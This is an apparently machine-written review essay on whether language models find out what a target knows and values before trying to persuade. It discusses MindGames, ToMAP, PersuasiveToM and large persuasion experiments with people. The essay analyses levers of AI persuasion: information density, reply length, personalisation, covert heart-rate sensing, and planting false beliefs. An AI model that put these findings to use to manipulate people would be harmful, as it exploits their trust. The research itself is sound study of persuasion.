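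Still, the extra information did not visibly help people. Under Good's theorem, free evidence can't hurt a persuader who reasons perfectly, but these players had to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information. Moore and colleagues suspect that many also had trouble understanding the instructions. Some people never won and others won every game they played, which supports this explanation. Many seem to have struggled mainly with choosing what to disclose, whether or not they knew the target's preferences.

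In about 40 per cent of games in the hidden condition, people's questions covered everything the target knew and liked. Even if all their wins in that condition came from those games, they still lost more than a quarter of them. People asked complete sets of questions about as often in the revealed condition, where they did not need to. Without the inferential questions, however, complete questioning was less common in the revealed condition, which suggests that people adjusted somewhat to what was on the screen.

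People who won tended to do so over several messages. In the hidden condition, participants' success rate was zero after the first message, about 20 per cent after the third and 29 per cent after the eighth. On average, they disclosed only half a fact in the first message.

### How often did o1-preview win?

Moore and colleagues tested five language models under the same rules, with 200 games per condition. They focused on OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering. In the revealed condition, it won 78 per cent of its games, far more than people did. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70 per cent. GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, which do not reason at such length, won 20 per cent or less.

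The paper's figures for o1-preview's success rate in the hidden condition are inconsistent. Moore and colleagues write that people scored 11 percentage points higher than o1-preview, which implies a rate of 18 per cent, and that o1-preview gained 68 points when they revealed the target's state, which implies 10 per cent. They give the model's usual success rate as 20 per cent when discussing variants of the game.

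The figure for o1-preview is most likely 18 per cent, which Moore (2025) gives in a post announcing the results. It also fits the reported comparison with people, which has a test statistic of 2.75. A simple test of people's 29 per cent against 18 per cent, with about 200 games each, gives 2.6, whereas it gives 4.8 if o1-preview won 10 per cent and 2.1 if it won 20. The 68 points may be the difference between 78 per cent and the 10 per cent baseline.

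This matters for the paper's claim that o1-preview did no better than chance. It won 18 per cent of its games, or about 36 out of 200. If its true success rate were 10 per cent and the games were independent, it would do that well only about four times in 10,000. The paper's test, which allows for differences between the five cover stories, shows no significant advantage (*p* = 0.133). The two results are compatible only if o1-preview did much better with some stories than with others. People still beat it in the hidden condition, but the evidence that it was guessing is weak. Moore, Cooper and colleagues call its performance in that condition surprising in *Mind Games* (2025), a summary that accompanies their code, given how rarely it asked about the target's state.

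o1-preview sometimes won by accident. In one published dialogue, it told the target that A would speed up development. In its second message, it admitted that C would increase public trust but argued that C would slow progress. The target disliked public trust, so the admission counted against C and put A in the lead. Three messages later, o1-preview still said it understood that public trust was important to the target. It did not ask which attributes mattered to the target until its seventh message, long after it had won. A count of its questions would include that one, even though it cannot have contributed to the win.

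Across the hidden games, o1-preview disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, nearly five times as many as people did, and asked less. In about an eighth of these games, it eventually disclosed so much that the target settled permanently on the proposal that was best for the target itself. This almost never happened in the revealed condition. o1-preview also made little use of its later messages, since its success rate was about the same after one message as after eight.

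### Changing the instructions

Moore and colleagues then changed the hidden game in four ways to find out why the models lost. Each model played 20 games per variant.

- In the non-mental variant, the persuader had to get an automated screening system to approve experiments with rare metals. The instructions avoided words such as "think" and "believe".
- The hint told the persuader that it might ask what the other player knew and liked, and that it would get truthful answers.
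- The worked game showed the persuader a complete example in which someone asked about the target's state and then disclosed only the necessary facts.
- The menu replaced free text with a fixed format that made the persuader choose whether to ask, disclose or do both.

o1-preview won 60 per cent of the time with the worked game and 80 per cent with the menu, which is about its rate in the revealed condition. Each figure is a rough estimate from twenty games, with a 95 per cent interval of about 39 to 78 per cent for the worked game and 58 to 92 per cent for the menu. Both intervals lie well above 18 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu.

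Moore and colleagues take this as evidence that o1-preview lost because it didn't ask questions, and all four variants made it ask more. But the two successful variants also changed other things. The worked game showed o1-preview how little to disclose. The menu gave it the target's tie-breaking rule in advance and removed the risk that GPT-4o would misread a message. The hint, which mainly encouraged questions, did not improve the models' performance.

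GPT-4o and the Llama models also asked more in every variant, sometimes in every game, but won no more often. They now passed the first two of the five tests of success, since they asked the right questions and got true answers, but they failed the third because they couldn't use the answers to choose facts well. They had done poorly in the revealed condition, apparently for the same reason. Asking helped only a model that could already solve the game when it had the information.

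### A newer model that did ask

In 2026, Moore and colleagues repeated the test with o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI, and compared it with the same 124 people. The model won 65 per cent of the revealed games and only 6 per cent of the hidden ones.

| Persuader | Hidden condition | Revealed condition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | probably 18% | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

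In the hidden condition, o3 made an average of 4.7 appeals per game, compared with 6.1 for people. It asked about three quarters as much as people did but won only about a fifth as often, so asking too few questions can't fully explain its lower win rate. In the revealed condition, o3 averaged only 3.3 appeals, so it seems to have responded somewhat to what it didn't know.

On average, o3 made 5.3 disclosures per hidden game, compared with 2.5 for people. According to the formula for random disclosure, someone who states five or six facts at random wins about 7.5 per cent of the time. That is close to o3's win rate, so its questions seem not to have helped it. Someone who states two or three facts at random wins between 2 and 5 per cent of the time, but people won 29 per cent of the time. These are averages over very different games, but they suggest that people chose their facts far better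 than chance and that o3 didn't.

The number of disclosures can't explain this either. In the revealed condition, o3 made 4.0 disclosures per game and still won most of the time, because repeating a fact the target already has does no harm. The difference is that o3 was given the target's values before its first message.

In one game, o3 lost because it asked about the target's values too late. In its first message, it praised A for raising both development speed and public trust, and criticised B for slowing development. It didn't ask about the target's values until its fourth message, when it checked whether speed and trust each counted as a plus. The target replied that it disliked both. By then, A had a score of −2. A also lowered safety, which the target disliked too, but disclosing that could raise A only to −1. B had gained a point for slowing development and could fall no lower than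 0. Every game is winnable at the start, so o3 had lost this one with its first message. Its later questions got true answers, but they could no longer help it win. In the end, o3 claimed that the effect on safety was a "10-unit swing", which made no difference because the program registers only the direction of an effect.

A single transcript doesn't show how often this happened. Counting the appeals a persuader makes before it discloses any fact new to the target would be a better measure than counting all its appeals. Researchers could also prevent the persuader from disclosing anything in the first two messages. If o3's success then rose towards 65 per cent, its main problem would be that it argues too early. If it stayed near 6 per cent, the problem would be what it asks or how it uses the answers.

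### What the failure says about theory of mind

Moore and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of two styles of theory of mind. They think people have a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce choices, notice what is missing from it, and ask about it, whereas o3 may only have learned associations between what people say and what they do. Those associations would be enough when the target's preferences are on the screen and the persuader has to match facts to them, but not when the persuader has to work out what to ask.

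This account does not easily explain why o1-preview probably won three times as often as o3. If neither model could plan around the target's state, both should have done about as well as random disclosure. Perhaps o1-preview used one of the simple recipes that beat the baseline. If so, a low score in the hidden condition may reflect a poor choice of recipe as well as a missing model of the target.

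The success of the worked game and the menu also has two possible explanations. This target answers everything truthfully, so a model can turn a hidden game into a revealed one by asking two questions. It might copy those questions from an example without understanding why they help. Or it might have understood the target well enough all along but not realised that the game rewards asking first. Either way, a short example or a menu could supply everything o1-preview lacked.

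The 2026 paper concedes several other explanations. One is that o3 plans poorly over several steps when it lacks information, whether or not that information is about a mind. If o1-preview had struggled with minds in particular, it should have done much better in the non-mental variant, where the target was a screening system. Moore and colleagues report large gains for it only with the worked game and the menu. This fits a more general weakness in gathering information before acting, though a moderate improvement could easily go undetected in 20 games.

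The paper also mentions working memory and keeping track of who knows what. Memory is a plausible explanation for people's mistakes but a weaker one for o3's, since o3 handled the same nine facts well in the revealed condition. Labelling errors by GPT-4o can't explain o3's results on their own either, because GPT-4o labelled the messages in both conditions. Those errors could still have done more damage in the hidden condition, where a missed question left the persuader without an answer.

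The remaining explanation is that the target is an unusually uncooperative partner. If Marta told Tom that a vegetarian diet was cheaper, he might reply that money wasn't the problem, and she would learn something without asking. The program would only repeat that the diet was cheaper. Moore and colleagues accept that this may handicap a persuader that relies on ordinary conversational cues, as a model trained on human dialogue might. The program announces that it will answer questions, but only in reply to a message with no facts or questions in it. In the lost game described above, this announcement came only after o3's fifth message.

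The newest model with a published result against the program appears to be o3, released in April 2025. OpenAI and its competitors have released several generations of models since then, so o3's 6 per cent is weak evidence of how current systems would perform. Slater and colleagues (2026) have tested a related ability, whether an AI agent can give another agent a particular belief by acting rather than by talking. Success at that would not show that a model asks before it argues.

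The original game may no longer be a fair test of newer models. In *Mind Games*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues argue that a good test should be new enough to be absent from a model's training data. But their paper has been public since July 2025, and it explains that the way to win is to ask what the target knows and likes before disclosing anything. A model trained on the paper could win by following that advice, so a fair test would now need a game where different questions are useful.

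## Other tests of whether language models find out what a target thinks

MindGames gives players a strong reason to ask questions, so it is a poor guide to how often language models ask them otherwise. Studies of more ordinary dialogue give a better idea. Researchers have also tested whether a model can infer what the target thinks from what the target says, without asking questions.

### How often models ask

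*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people at the same points in the same conversations. In one set of 100 conversations, one online worker tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay to charity. At each of the persuader's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They used GPT-4 to find follow-up questions in both the persuaders' messages and GPT-3.5's. A follow-up question asks the other person to say more about something they have already said.

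The human persuaders asked fairly few follow-up questions, in 8.2 per cent of their messages, and GPT-3.5 asked them in 1.7 per cent. The timing of GPT-3.5's questions matched that of the human ones no better than chance. In emotional support conversations, the rates were 27.9 per cent for people and 10.8 per cent for GPT-3.5, and in English lessons they were almost equal, at 12.0 and 11.6 per cent. An opener such as "Have you heard of this charity?" doesn't count as a follow-up question, so both kinds of persuader may have asked more questions than these figures include.

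GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the study also looked at why a model might not ask. Developers usually finish a chatbot by training it on which replies people prefer. A version of Mistral, a small open model, asked follow-up questions in 20.0 per cent of its emotional-support messages before this step and 16.0 per cent after it. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes such behaviour, though the margins of error on these two figures overlap. Adding an instruction to the prompt had a much larger effect, raising GPT-3.5's rate from 10.8 to 42.3 per cent, well above the human rate. As with the MindGames prompt variants, it was easy to get a model to ask more. The timing of its questions also improved, but its agreement with people on when to ask was still low (kappa 0.26).

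In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. They report that the models were three times less likely than humans to ask for or offer clarification, and sixteen times less likely to follow up. But the humans here are the models' users, who have a different role in the conversation. For example, a user's "Can you make it longer?" counts as a follow-up, although it is an instruction and not evidence that the user is curious about the model's state.

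People who played the part of an assistant in another set of dialogues make a fairer comparison. They clarified in 2 per cent of their turns, the same rate as the models, but they followed up more. Their users made 1.7 times as many follow-ups as they did, while the models' users made 15.6 times as many as the models. The models also gave people more than they had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the human assistants. The tasks in the two sets of dialogues differed, so some of this gap may come from what people wanted. Still, giving more than was asked for resembles what o1-preview did in MindGames, where it opened by disclosing several facts at once.

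None of the assistants in these logs was assigned to persuade anyone, so the logs show what models do by default. Asking more often isn't always better, since a model that asked a question at every turn would be tiresome. Shaikh and colleagues therefore used about 1,800 logged tasks to build a test that requires a model to ask selectively, and most of the leading models they tried did poorly.

### Inferring the target's state from a transcript

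A model that rarely asks may still notice what people reveal. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 525 written dialogues. In one, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but she would rather go shopping. After each exchange, the model answers multiple-choice questions about whether Alice is now likely to go, what Bob and Alice each think of the other's attitude, what each intends, and what strategy Bob will use next. The model reads the dialogue as an onlooker, so it has to infer Alice's state without asking her anything.

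Most of the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, easily identified what the persuader wanted, and GPT-4o was right 99 per cent of the time. They had more trouble judging the target's inclination, which shifts as the conversation goes on. Three graduate students judged it correctly 85 per cent of the time, the best model 71 per cent and GPT-4o 50 per cent. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. The models made many of their mistakes in the middle of a dialogue, when the target had begun to waver.

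Yu and colleagues also told the models to reason step by step before answering. This raised GPT-4o's score on questions about the target's inclination to 69 per cent but lowered the score of InternLM-2.5, which had done best, from 71 to 51. It helped more with predicting the persuader's next strategy, where most models improved a little.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the design still limits what any model's score could show. Yu and colleagues use "desire" for Alice's current inclination to go, which depends on both what she knows and what she values, as does the answer to "What is your preferred proposal?" in MindGames. Their belief questions are about what each speaker thinks of the other's attitude. A model could answer all of these questions correctly about Tom without realising that he thinks any dinner without meat takes an hour. The target in every dialogue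 ends up agreeing to the proposal or at least considering it, so a model can do fairly well on the last exchanges by always predicting that outcome.

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, relabelled 504 of these dialogues in more detail. For each turn, they recorded whether the target was unwilling, hesitant or willing, what the target saw as reasons for and against, and which of nine strategies the persuader used. Their method infers the target's desire, uses that to infer the target's beliefs, and then uses both to choose a strategy. At each step, it looks up similar moments among 1,564 labelled examples.

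Suppose the model alone assigns a probability of 0.6 to a target being hesitant and 0.4 to the target being unwilling, but four of the five most similar examples involve an unwilling target and one a hesitant target. The method weights the model and the examples equally, so the probability of "unwilling" becomes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the method chooses "unwilling". For beliefs, it adds the examples to the prompt and has the model write its own description. For strategy, it averages again but gives the examples 70 per cent of the weight.

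Ma and colleagues tested this on 100 dialogues, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Desire | Beliefs | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 50.4 | 38.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with the three-step method | 72.8 | 54.6 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5 alone | 71.6 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5 reasoning step by step | 70.9 | 22.7 | 21.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the method's lead over GPT-5 on beliefs as 22.8 points, but these figures make it 32.8.

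Some of the improvement probably comes from learning how the annotators label things. In one dialogue, Mary urges John to study online privacy before a job interview. He thanks her but says he isn't sure how relevant it is. The annotators labelled him unwilling, while GPT-5 labelled him hesitant, which seems reasonable. The strategy scores have a similar problem, because the "correct" strategy is whatever the persuader in the script did next. The most common strategy, expressing a view, makes up 30 per cent of the persuaders' moves in the full set. If the test dialogues are typical, a program that always chose it would score higher than GPT-5. GPT-5's low score is therefore weak evidence that it would choose bad strategies with a real target.

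Questions about the target's concerns or motives make up only 4.8 per cent of the persuaders' moves in these dialogues. A persuader that learns strategy from these examples will also learn to ask few such questions.

### Training a persuader to predict its target

Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, went beyond transcripts and trained models to persuade. The target was also a language model, which the researchers instructed to start out opposed to some claim. Each side sent three messages. After each of the target's messages, the researchers asked it, outside the conversation, how far it agreed with the claim and with its opposite, on scales from 0 to 4. They asked about both because models sometimes agree with a statement and its negation. They combined the answers as

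agreement = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite)/8.

A target that answers 1 and 3 has an agreement of 0.25. If it answers 2 and 2 after the next argument, its agreement rises to 0.5, a shift of 25 points. Han and colleagues trained the persuader by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever gets a high reward. The main reward was the gain in agreement divided by the largest gain still possible, so the reward for this argument would be 0.25/0.75, or a third.

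The persuader lists likely objections to the claim, and a separate small program estimates from the conversation how strongly the target holds each one. In a debate about the American vice-presidency, the program might estimate that the target firmly believes the country needs someone to succeed the president but is only half convinced that the vice-president's casting vote in the Senate matters. The persuader can then choose which belief to challenge without asking the target about its views.

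The next table gives the average shift in agreement when Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, tried to persuade a larger model from the same family.

| Training and information | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| No training, no added information | 8.4 |
| No training, likely objections and estimated attitudes | 8.2 |
| Training without added information | 14.7 |
| Training with likely objections only | 11.9 |
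| Training with likely objections and estimated attitudes | 19.2 |
| Training with likely objections and attitudes obtained by asking | 19.4 |

Information about the target did not help the model until it had trained with it. Larger models could use the information slightly better without training, and GPT-4o's shift rose from 10.2 to 11.7. Prompting GPT-4o to think longer raised its shift to 12.1, but the same prompt made almost no difference to DeepSeek-R1, which already reasons at length. The trained persuader did use the information, since its shift fell from 19.2 to 14.5 when Han and colleagues withheld it.

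A list of likely objections without the target's attitudes was worse than no list. Marta might have the same trouble with Tom if she prepared answers to every common defence of eating meat and spent the evening rebutting arguments he had never believed.

Estimating the target's attitudes worked about as well as asking, but this is a poor guide to whether Marta should ask Tom. In ToMAP, the questions took up none of the conversation and couldn't make the target suspicious. They worked like the oracle that Harris and colleagues imagined, which reports on the target from outside. Estimation was also unusually easy, because the small program had trained on about 25,000 examples of how that same target model responded. Marta has nothing like that many examples of how her brother responds, so she may learn more by asking him one question than by trying to predict his attitudes.

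Some of what the persuader learned also seems to have been specific to the target it trained with. Against Llama 3.1, the version with estimated attitudes produced a shift of 11.3 points, slightly less than the 12.9 points for the version trained without them. Against Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, the first version did barely better than the untrained model. Training carried over better to other targets when Han and colleagues used a small Llama model as the persuader.

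### Changing beliefs without talking

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can give characters particular beliefs by controlling what they see. In an example from the study's instructions, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception while she can't see it. Harder tasks involve beliefs about other characters' beliefs, or several goals at once.

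GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. On the 440 tasks that required a false belief, it succeeded in 350, or about 80 per cent, while people succeeded in about 55 per cent. The 40 participants had all passed two practice tasks. They used a drag-and-drop display because people had done unexpectedly badly with a text version like the one the models used. Both models and people did better when the goal was a true belief.

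This is evidence that GPT-5 can plan changes in what others believe when it has all the relevant information, much as o3 could in the revealed condition of MindGames. It doesn't show whether GPT-5 would ask others what they know or value, because the instructions supply the goals and the model can work out what each character believes from what it has let them see. The model also has no way to ask, since its six possible actions only move people or objects, or change an object's properties. The characters go wherever the model sends them and have no motivational states to discover.

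The study does give a reason to be cautious about tests like PersuasiveToM, because it shows that a model can describe beliefs correctly without being able to bring them about. Slater and colleagues turned each task into a story and asked the models who believed what. Among the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 failed 62 after answering the questions correctly, and completed 74 despite getting the questions wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions correctly for 355 tasks but completed only 209.

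### How well a model stands in for a person

Han and colleagues defend using models as targets partly because persuading models has practical uses of its own, for instance in customer service. To check the targets' reports, they had human experts read 100 of the conversations and judge the target's final attitude on the same five-point scale. The experts agreed with the target's own report 78 per cent of the time. The reports therefore mostly fit what the targets had said, but people who heard the same arguments might have reacted quite differently.

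GPT-4o shifted Phi-4 by an average of 24 points and Llama 3.1 by only 3, on the same sets of topics. These can't both be close to how a typical person would respond, and a researcher who tested only one of the two models would reach a very different conclusion about how persuasive GPT-4o is depending on which one they chose.

A model playing a person may also be too candid. Tom had a reason to exaggerate his doubts about the vegetarian meals, but a model playing Tom won't have to pay for them or eat them, so it may answer without exaggerating unless it is instructed to bargain. It may also give in too easily, because it has no habits to break and opposes the claim only because it was instructed to. Tests on such a model could overstate both how much Marta would learn by asking and how far her arguments would move her brother.

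But they could also understate the value of asking. The real Tom can tell Marta that he has twenty minutes to make dinner before his children get hungry. Unless researchers give a model such a fact, it has to invent an answer, and it may well invent a typical one that another model could have guessed. Han and colleagues found that the objections their persuader predicted were similar in meaning to those the target models produced. This may partly explain why estimating attitudes worked as well as asking for them.

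To measure these errors, researchers would have to put the same questions and arguments to people and to models playing those people, then compare their answers and changes of mind. To measure candour, they would also need something to check the answers against, such as what each person later buys.

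## Experiments that give AI persuaders the target's views

Other experiments have had AI systems try to persuade real people, who have habits to break and may hold back in their answers. Researchers usually give the persuader some information about the target before the conversation, such as demographic forms, personality questionnaires or the target's written explanation of their own opinions. In one experiment, the chatbot received heart rates and pupil sizes. In a few, the persuader had to learn about the target by asking questions during the conversation.

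Only some of this counts as elicitation. Written explanations do, and so do answers to a values survey or to questions in conversation. A demographic form mostly doesn't, because if Marta learned only that Tom was a 41-year-old man with a job and a degree, she would still have to guess what he knew about beef and how much he cared about his evenings. Bodily signals don't count either, because they are collected without asking the target anything.

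When researchers collect information about the target beforehand, the experiment measures only how much that information helps the persuader. To measure the effect of asking, researchers need to have the persuader ask during the conversation, so that the drawbacks of asking also affect the result.

### Where the 81 per cent comes from

The best-known figure in this field comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In 600 online debates, 900 participants each spent ten minutes arguing an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after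 the debate.

Participants who debated GPT-4 with a profile had 81.2 per cent higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than those who debated a person. A participant with an even chance of ending above some point on the agreement scale after debating a person would have about a 64 per cent chance after debating GPT-4 with a profile. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), reported an increase of 81.7 per cent, based on 820 participants.

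This result compares GPT-4, which had a profile, with human debaters who did not. It therefore combines the effect of the profile with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4, although people often quote it as the effect of personalisation.

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, compared with a human without a profile |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% (not significant) |
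| Human with a profile | −15.7% (not significant) |

The effect of the profile on GPT-4 is 1.812 divided by 1.219, which is 1.487, or a rise of 48.7 per cent. The 2025 paper reported this difference as statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected *p*-value is 0.07, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 2.9 per cent to a rise of 127.6 per cent. GPT-4 may well have benefited from the profiles, but the experiment was too small to establish it. Human debaters did no better with a profile, much as people in MindGames did no better when they could see the target's state.

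*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) repeats the misreading in calculating how many participants its trial needed. It takes 81.2 per cent as the effect of personalisation and converts it to a standardised effect of 0.33. The same conversion gives 0.22 for a rise of 48.7 per cent. The trial itself can't measure the effect of personalisation, because every model in it wrote from the reader's profile. Among its 835 participants, GPT-4's personalised texts changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did.

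Participants in the debates also argued whichever side the researchers gave them, so their arguments didn't necessarily reveal their own views. A profile might be more useful there than in a conversation where people say what they think.

### Tailoring to the wrong person

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write all the messages to separate the effect of the profile from the effect of the persuader. Each participant read one message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. GPT-4 tailored some messages to the reader's true demographic and political attributes and others to false ones. Another group read an untailored message that GPT-4 had written to be as persuasive as possible.

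Compared with a control group, the untailored message raised support by an average of 6.20 percentage points, accurate tailoring by 4.83 and false tailoring by 3.12. The difference between accurate tailoring and either of the other two could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's messages did about as well when based on nine attributes as when based on one.

The average doesn't show some differences between issues. On support for NATO, accurate tailoring shifted opinion by 5.62 points and false tailoring by only 0.96, so the profile's accuracy mattered. But the untailored message did better than either, with a shift of 8.37 points. On sanctions against China, the untailored message shifted opinion by 11.94 points, compared with 7.29 for accurate tailoring. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because GPT-4 had instructions to tailor its message and so couldn't use the best general argument instead.

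Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may have little to do with the reader's attributes. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what people in a given group believe, or treated them all as typical members of it. Tom, for example, would probably dislike a message about meat that assumed he loved barbecues because of his age and gender. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts rejected the conclusion that AI can't make personalisation work, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage.

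### Personality and written reasons

A questionnaire about personality or preferences gets closer to what motivates a person. Dalmiere and colleagues describe four experiments by Matz and colleagues, with a total of 1,788 participants, on topics such as exercise, the environment and donating to charity. Messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's preferences influenced them more than untailored ones did. This is the clearest result in favour of tailoring, but these experiments differ from the political ones in their topics and in the kind of information the model had.

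Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) also used personality in *LLM-Generated Ads*, but they tested whether a language model could tailor ads as well as human writers. In one experiment, 400 participants chose ads the model had tailored to a personality trait over human-written ads for the same trait 51.1 per cent of the time. In another, both sides instead used general techniques, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and 800 participants chose the model's ads 59.1 per cent of the time. The model therefore had an advantage only when neither side tailored its ads, although neither experiment compared tailored with untailored ads directly.

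The largest test is reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models talked with 76,977 adults in Britain about 707 political issues. Before the conversation, each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. In the first of three experiments, the researchers added the rating and explanation to the model's instructions for only some participants. In the later experiments, they also trained models using such information and nine further facts about each participant, including age, ideology and how important the issue was to them.

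Personalisation increased the attitude shift by an average of 0.43 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.22 to 0.64. Without it, the models shifted attitudes by 8.5 points, so giving them the target's views made them about 5 per cent more persuasive. No method of personalisation added more than one point.

This estimate isolates the value of knowing someone's views in advance unusually well. Everyone wrote an explanation, whether or not the model saw it, so any effect of having to think up reasons was the same in both groups. Participants also wrote before they met the persuader, so they had less reason to bargain than Tom had with Marta. But the models that didn't see the explanations could still learn participants' views during the conversations, which lasted seven turns on average.

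In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that account over three rounds. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The comparison group talked with the model about something unrelated, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from giving the model each participant's reasons. *Just the Facts* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, removed parts of the treatment and found that most of the effect disappeared when the model couldn't use facts and evidence.

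The explanations may still have mattered because the model could use them to choose which facts to present. One person may believe the moon landings were faked because of the shadows in the photographs, and another because they distrust the government in general. A model that addresses the wrong reason wastes its three rounds. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to compare the full treatment with a model given only the theory's name.

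### Telling a model to listen first

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the effect of asking people about their views. For each conversation, they gave the model one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. One set was based on deep canvassing, a method in which campaigners listen to a voter's views before making their case. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the preprint of the study, describes these instructions as focusing first on "comprehensively eliciting or listening to the users' views". Another set told the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence, and a basic set told it only to be as persuasive as it could.

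The model shifted attitudes by 10.60 points with the information instructions and 8.34 with the basic ones. It was significantly less persuasive with instructions to use deep canvassing or to fit the case to the listener's moral values than with the basic ones.

This is the most direct evidence against asking first, but a model that spends its early messages on questions also has fewer left for argument. Participants could stop after two turns and keep their fixed payment, so some may have left before the model made its case.

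Persuasion seems to have depended on facts. GPT-4o and human fact-checkers counted the checkable claims in the conversations, and across the different instructions, each extra claim went with a further shift of about 0.30 points. If questions displaced five claims, the model would lose 1.5 points at that rate, more than three times the average gain from knowing the target's views in advance. The calculation is rough, because instructions that led to more claims also changed the model's manner in other ways, but it shows how asking questions could make the model less persuasive even when the answers are useful.

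The models may also have asked questions but made little use of the answers, as GPT-4o did in MindGames when the instructions led it to ask more. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to these strategies as current AI carries them out, and the models they tested date from May 2025 or earlier. A better test of asking would hold the number of facts constant and vary only whether the model first found out which ones the target needed.

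### Persuaders who can say everything

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that tested how much the quantity of information contributes to persuasion. They compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The table shows results from conversations about British policy, measured against people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

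| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems used the information strategy that had done best in 2025. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to about 51 words per reply and matched the debaters' delay, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

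Hackenburg and colleagues explain the AI's lead by the number of words, the speed of replies and the number of checkable claims. None of these measures counts questions, so they can't show whether the debaters asked more than the AI did, or whether those who asked did better. They do show that the AI didn't need to understand its targets better to win. If it did understand them better, that wasn't enough to put it ahead once it had to write at human length.

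The restricted AI would be a good one to use to test whether asking helps, because it is limited to 50 words at a time and has to choose among its points, as Marta does. Almost anyone who argues by talking has to choose too, so the results with unrestricted AI are a poor guide to how much people should ask.

### Signals from the body

Persuaders may have less need to ask if they can read the target in some other way. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and talk with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half the conversations, the model received measures of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the last exchange, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after two of their four conversations.

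Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 per cent of those with sensing and 26 per cent of those without. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with a wide interval of 0.06 to 1.07.

The chatbot also asked less when it had the signals. On average, 67.9 per cent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 91.9 per cent without the signals. The experiment can't establish whether the signals replaced the questions. A question mark may belong to a rhetorical question, and Wei and colleagues don't know whether the change in style was related to the change in opinions.

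It is also unclear whether the signals gave the chatbot any information about the person. In the conversations without sensing, the researchers removed both the data and the instruction to infer the person's state. In a preliminary test, judges saw the model adapt to emotion in almost every reply when it had both, and in 15 per cent of replies when it had only the instruction. So the data changed what the model wrote, but another person's heart rate might have changed it just as much. Repeating the experiment with data swapped between participants would settle this. Even if the readings were accurate, a faster pulse might show Marta that Tom was agitated, but not whether the cause was animals, money or his sister.

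### Values that change during the conversation

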